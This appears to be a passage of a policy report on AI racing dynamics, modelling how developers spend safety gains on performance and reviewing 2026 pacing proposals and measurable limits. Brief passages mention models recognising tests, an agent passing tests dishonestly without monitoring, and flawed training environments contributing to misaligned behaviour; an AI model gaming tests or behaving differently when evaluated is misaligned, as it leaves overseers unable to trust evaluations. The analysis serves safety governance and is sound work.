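| | A's strength | B's strength | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
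|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 10 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| Better reward, no cap | 20 | 20 | 50% | 33% |
| Better reward, both capped at 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 17% |
| Better reward, only A capped at 10 | 10 | 16.5 | 38% | 23% |

When both developers double their strength from 10 to 20, neither gains an advantage, because each still wins half the time. Each can then expect 0.33 of the prize, compared with 0.42 if both had stayed at 10. But if one stays at 10, the other does better by going higher.

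Stronger optimization cancels the whole safety gain here because doubling strength always doubles a developer's appeal to the market. With diminishing returns, it cancels only part of the gain. If appeal levels off as x/(1 + x), halving k from 0.2 to 0.1 raises strength from 1 to 1.6 and cuts the risk from 20% to 16%. The risk would have fallen to 10% if strength had stayed the same, so the increase in strength cancels about three-fifths of the gain. Returns to optimization usually diminish, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, so a partial loss seems more realistic.

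Modeling Cooperation adds that firms can compensate even without competitors, but that competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation often make compensation worse. More competitors also raise the risk of disaster, which is 44% in the contest when there are five developers instead of two. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a similar result from a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter.

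### Developers who have no room to compensate

Firms can't offset a safety improvement by increasing performance if they are already at a performance boundary, a level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. In the model of Trager and colleagues, every safety improvement then reduces risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements may help most when developers are reckless, because reckless developers are already at the boundary, while cautious ones can still increase performance.

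Suppose neither developer in the contest can go above a strength of 16. As the reward improves, both first climb from 10 to 16, and the risk stays at 33%. Once they reach that limit, further improvements lower the risk. It falls to 27% when k is half its original value and to 13% when k is a quarter of it.

A binding cap on optimization should limit developers in the same way that cost does in the model, although this is an inference. With both developers capped at 10, halving k halves the risk. A cap of 25 would have no effect, because neither developer wants to go beyond 20. A cap that rose with reliability, from 10 to 20 as k halved, would also have no effect, because it would allow the full increase that competition rewards.

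Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out the possibility that safety work helps researchers push the boundary outwards, in which case developers would again spend some of the safety gain on performance. A cap on optimization has a similar weakness, because developers can still compete by using larger pretrained models.

### When safer technology makes disaster more likely

A safety improvement can also increase overall risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse states racing to deploy risky technology, such as military AI, before they know how to make it safe. They find that when rivals aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

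Enmity, which in these models is how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with suffering a disaster, matters here. In an invented example, a state has two versions of a technology. The cautious version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the powerful version has a 12% chance, which safety research then cuts to 6%. If there is no disaster, the cautious version wins half the time and the powerful version wins three-quarters of the time. The harm from a disaster is 1, and the harm from losing equals the level of enmity. For simplicity, the rival never causes a disaster.

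| Enmity | Risk of powerful version | Expected cost, cautious | Expected cost, powerful | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.118 | 0.164 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.118 | 0.107 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.265 | 0.230 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.265 | 0.178 | 6% |

When enmity is low, the research makes the powerful version just safe enough to be worth using, so the state switches to it and the chance of disaster triples. A state with high enmity was already using the powerful version, so the research halves its risk. This doesn't justify hostility, because the hostile state started with six times the risk. Research that got the powerful version's risk below 2% would help in both cases.

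Modeling Cooperation considers an outright increase in risk very unlikely in practice, because in the tradeoff model it requires two restrictive assumptions. The jump in the example also depends on having only two versions to choose from. But some decisions about AI are all-or-nothing. A developer who has kept a coding agent away from live systems might give it access after improving its reward, and the agent could then do harm that was impossible before.

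In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If enmity is high and the state is not far behind, it uses the technology without waiting, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

An older, simpler model allows more optimism about safety gains. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest c − s wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

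Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. The second developer can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1 - e)\,s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 25%. If a breakthrough halves how much safety slows it down, that limit rises to 50%. The leader keeps the added safety because it only has to stay ahead and gains nothing from further performance. In the contest between A and B, however, every extra bit of performance raised the chance of winning, so both kept using their safety gains to increase performance.

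Even so, a 50% chance of disaster is still high. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. Bova and colleagues show that the leader can take more safety precautions if every developer pledges part of any enormous profits to good causes, since the leader then has less to lose by falling behind.

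### A laboratory race

All these models assume that people calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development.

Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. In each round, Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending the race, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player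 had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe would average 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 27 points each if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, the chance of losing the prize through that choice would be about 7% with the 60% maximum and 10% with the 90% maximum.

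The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often with the 90% maximum as with the 60% one, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis afterwards:

- If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high. That would take a player from a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.
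- If both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

The result about opponents held up in every version of the analysis. The result about leads, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

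The failed prediction is evidence about risk compensation. Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is a safety improvement, and players kept that gain rather than choosing Unsafe more often. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added later, but the difference was not significant after accounting for how each race had gone.

An experiment like this can show that people with no particular taste for risk will match a rival's risky behaviour. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. The experiment also left out harm to outsiders, which might make real companies less careful. It left out regulators and reputations too, which might make them more careful. The effect sizes come from people playing for small stakes over about nine rounds, so they aren't suitable for forecasts about AI companies.

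### When a safety margin pays

Competition pushes against safety only where making a system safer reduces its performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call this loss of performance the safety tax, a term they take from Paul Christiano. In their model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and a number θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If a developer doubles both amounts, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% when θ is 0.5.

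The tax can be small or even negative if only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but crashed often. The same may be true of coding agents. The Qwen Team's monitored agent passed fewer tests than the unmonitored one but produced 50% more honest solutions, so a customer who needs working software should prefer the monitored agent.

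However, customers can only reward safety they can see. They noticed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but if they compare products using measures similar to the developer's, they will probably miss the harms the developer missed.

One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 specialists, commented that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. But a backlash would harm careful developers along with careless ones, so no single company has enough reason to prevent such an accident. The survey also includes a suggestion that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.

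*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. The contest between A and B suggests these two factors may lower risk without protecting later safety gains. If the winner had to pay damages equal to the prize after a disaster, the risk would fall from 33% to 17%. The same happens if customers care enough about safety, for example if a developer's appeal is x(1 − kx)³ instead of x. But in both cases, a reward that halves k still leads both developers to double their strength, and the risk stays at 17%. With diminishing returns, the developers would keep part of the safety gain, as before.

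The strongest commercial reason to hold back may be the effect on rivals. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, which sometimes leaves every firm better off. The same happens in the contest. If only A is capped at 10, B chooses 16.5 instead of 20, because extra performance is worth less against a weaker rival. The chance of disaster drops from 33% to 23%, and A's expected profit falls by only about 5%. With a looser cap of about 17, A would earn about 1% more than with no cap. A stricter cap becomes more attractive if a disaster caused by B would also hurt A, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume.

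This works only if the rival knows about the cap and believes it will last. The players in the experiment could see each other's last move and were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just chosen it. AI developers publish so little about how hard they optimize that a rival would have trouble telling whether an announced cap was real.

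## Rules that could keep a cap in place

A developer that caps optimization when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, and the rivals can't easily confirm that the cap exists. Two economic models from late 2026 cover when companies would hold back together and how much one company achieves by holding back alone. Both are about the overall pace of AI development, so applying them to optimization strength takes some inference.

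### When rivals slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate, called the hazard (λ), can grow with the distance above the threshold, but the arithmetic is simpler if it is constant.

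Before a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate e^(αA_i − βA_j), where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. Suppose both firms are level with the threshold. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, and gets (1 − g)β back if its rival slows too. Pacing together, which means both moving at speed g, is therefore at least as good as racing together when

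$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

A firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down only when λ is above (1 − g)α. Between these two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so neither firm gains by changing course alone. The outcome then depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The table uses parameters from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3). The hazards are constant and were chosen for illustration. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

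| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium if capabilities are public | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing | Any |

A safety improvement can make cooperation harder here. If it cuts the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, two firms that were pacing safely will start to race, and the chance of disaster goes from zero to 33% per unit of time. An improvement that makes the safe level of capability rise faster has the opposite effect. With g at 0.7 instead of 0.5, pacing becomes possible at any hazard of 0.3 or more. A better reward specification could therefore make cooperation easier if it raises the safe level of capability, or harder if it only makes systems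 above that level less dangerous.

The last column of the table shows why hidden capabilities matter. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. In the middle rows, the threat of a race deters both firms from racing, because each will race if it catches the other doing so. But a firm that cheats can race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built. If the delay is long enough, cheating is worthwhile even though it starts a race.

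Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Optimization strength is probably harder to observe than capability, because rivals can test a released model but can't tell from its answers how far training moved it from its reference policy.

### Why pacing leaves no safety margin

When the two firms pace, they keep their capability exactly at the threshold, so they speed up if alignment research does. This is a reliability-indexed cap in which firms use every safety gain to increase capability.

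The result comes from the assumption that the hazard is zero everywhere at or below the threshold. A firm that stayed a little below it would earn less and be no safer. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. If they overestimated it even slightly, they would stay above it permanently, and with a constant hazard of 0.9 they would face a 59% chance of disaster in each unit of time. Real developers have to estimate the safe level, so unlike the firms in the model, they have a reason to leave a margin.

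Suppose instead that the hazard rose smoothly and was already positive below the threshold. Two firms that maximized their joint profit might then stay some distance below the threshold. But as later safety gains raised the threshold, the firms would increase capability to keep the same distance, because the tradeoff between profit and hazard would be the same at every point.

Late cooperation may also fail. Models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and firms lose profit by waiting. At a hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms wait for safety to catch up only if their capability is less than about 0.06 units ahead of it, and otherwise keep racing.

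### One company's cap against a common cap

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three labs. Each lab divides its computing power between research that makes models more capable, safety research (fixed at 5%) and serving customers. A lab that advances more slowly has more safety knowledge when it reaches a given level of capability. The race runs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

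| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06% (its rivals 35%) | – | 57% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

When one lab restrains itself alone, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule. In the earlier contest between developers A and B, capping A alone reduced risk by about three-fifths as much as capping both. That contest had only one uncapped rival, while Gan's has two. Rivals' responses also depend on the size of the commercial prize, and if it were small enough, they would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

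The labs race because each would need a large reduction in hazard to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the month has to lower cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points to make up for earning profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the delay worsens its odds of winning the prize, which adds the other 7.5.

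These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The 69 months is a result, but it comes from a rule that maximizes the labs' joint profit and ignores revenue from customers during the race. Few companies would agree to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The benefit is also much smaller if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25%, which a common rule lowers to 3.8%.

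Gan also estimates how much of a safety gain labs would cancel by racing faster. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But racing labs respond by raising their research share to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. For the larger improvements tested, too, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so this is again partial risk compensation. The common rule also loosens, from 0.06% to 0.22%, because its purpose is joint profit, so an agreement between companies wouldn't necessarily produce a fixed cap.

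In the model, labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Gan notes that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The 2026 pacing debate

The idea of a common limit moved from theory to public debate in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Amodei had raised the slowness of institutions before.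 His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

Critics including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. This is also a serious objection to a cap on optimization, because an established company with a strong pretrained model loses less from the cap than a newcomer hoping to catch up through better reinforcement learning.

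On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

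The accord has four layers: each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that those controls work, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety and the rest to capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

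The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could negotiate a limit at these meetings. Gan adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that a rule on research pace should be separate from any agreement on prices or output.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on November 22. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would commit not to cross a shared limit, based on this and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. This is also an indexed cap, but it would rise with progress in oversight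 rather than with the reward's accuracy score.

Pachocki expects new capabilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a developer would pass through this range in about seven weeks, which leaves little time to negotiate once the loss gets close to it.

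### What a rule could measure

**Pretraining loss.** A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict the optimization this report is about, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

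Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The second, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third, also from that report, is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence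 that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A badly chosen cap could increase optimization against imperfect rewards, because companies that can't improve the pretrained model will compete on post-training instead.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 nats on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it wouldn't stop deliberate manipulation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would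 presumably score badly on ordinary text. They think a limit on loss would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals.

**Training compute.** Governments can observe large data centres more easily than what happens inside a model, so computing power is an attractive basis for rules. But Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring big clusters. If developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, a fixed limit will permit a more capable model every year, and probably harder optimization too.

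**Research compute.** Companies could instead limit the share of their computing power that goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job's processor hours, user, model and data, and publish the totals by type of job. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They think basic logs are too weak to verify a slowdown if a company has strong reasons to evade it, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

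Auditors could use the same logs to measure how much computing power goes to reinforcement learning. Capping that amount would limit optimization only roughly, since a company could concentrate its computing power on one flawed test. Auditors would also have to decide how to classify work on better rewards. If it counted as capability research, a company at its limit would have to give up some other research to improve its rewards, so the rule could discourage work that reduces risk.

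**KL divergence** comes closest to measuring what the cap is meant to control. An evaluator with access to both models could estimate it from a sample of the trained model's answers, which takes little compute compared with training. Choosing the reference policy is harder. A developer could train a new starting model on an optimized model's answers and then name it as the reference, which would reset the measured divergence to zero. To prevent this, a rule would have to fix the reference at an early pretrained model and count every later stage of training. Even then, as in the worst cases for KL budgets, the average divergence can be small when one rare and harmful output has become much more likely.

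**Tested capability.** 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan wants to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would work like the performance boundary in the model by Trager and colleagues, so a company that had reached it would have less reason to optimize harder. But the limit would also block harmless improvements, and it would depend on tests that models increasingly recognize as tests, a trend Pachocki expects to continue.

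A workable rule would probably combine a limit on KL divergence or reinforcement learning with a test of overall capability, because each partly covers a gap left by the other. The limit restricts how hard a company optimizes a model against its rewards, and the test detects capability gains from other sources.

### Existing rules and the problem of checking them

No law or company framework appears to limit optimization strength itself. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute (10²⁵ operations) to identify general-purpose models whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit how hard those developers optimize. Company frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, generally tie safeguards to what a model can do in tests. A developer could therefore comply with all of them while using every improvement in its rewards to raise performance rather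 than reduce risk.

Verification is improving slowly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could ask whether the company had raised optimization strength after improving a reward, which none of the three measurements would show.

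Outside assessors might not be able to publish all their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own cap would have to take those conclusions on trust.

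A cap may be easier to certify than the pace of research. An evaluator would only need to report whether a company had stayed within an agreed KL limit, measured from a specified starting model, without revealing the company's training methods. Companies could agree on the limit and the starting model before training, when none of them knows how much it would gain by breaking the agreement.
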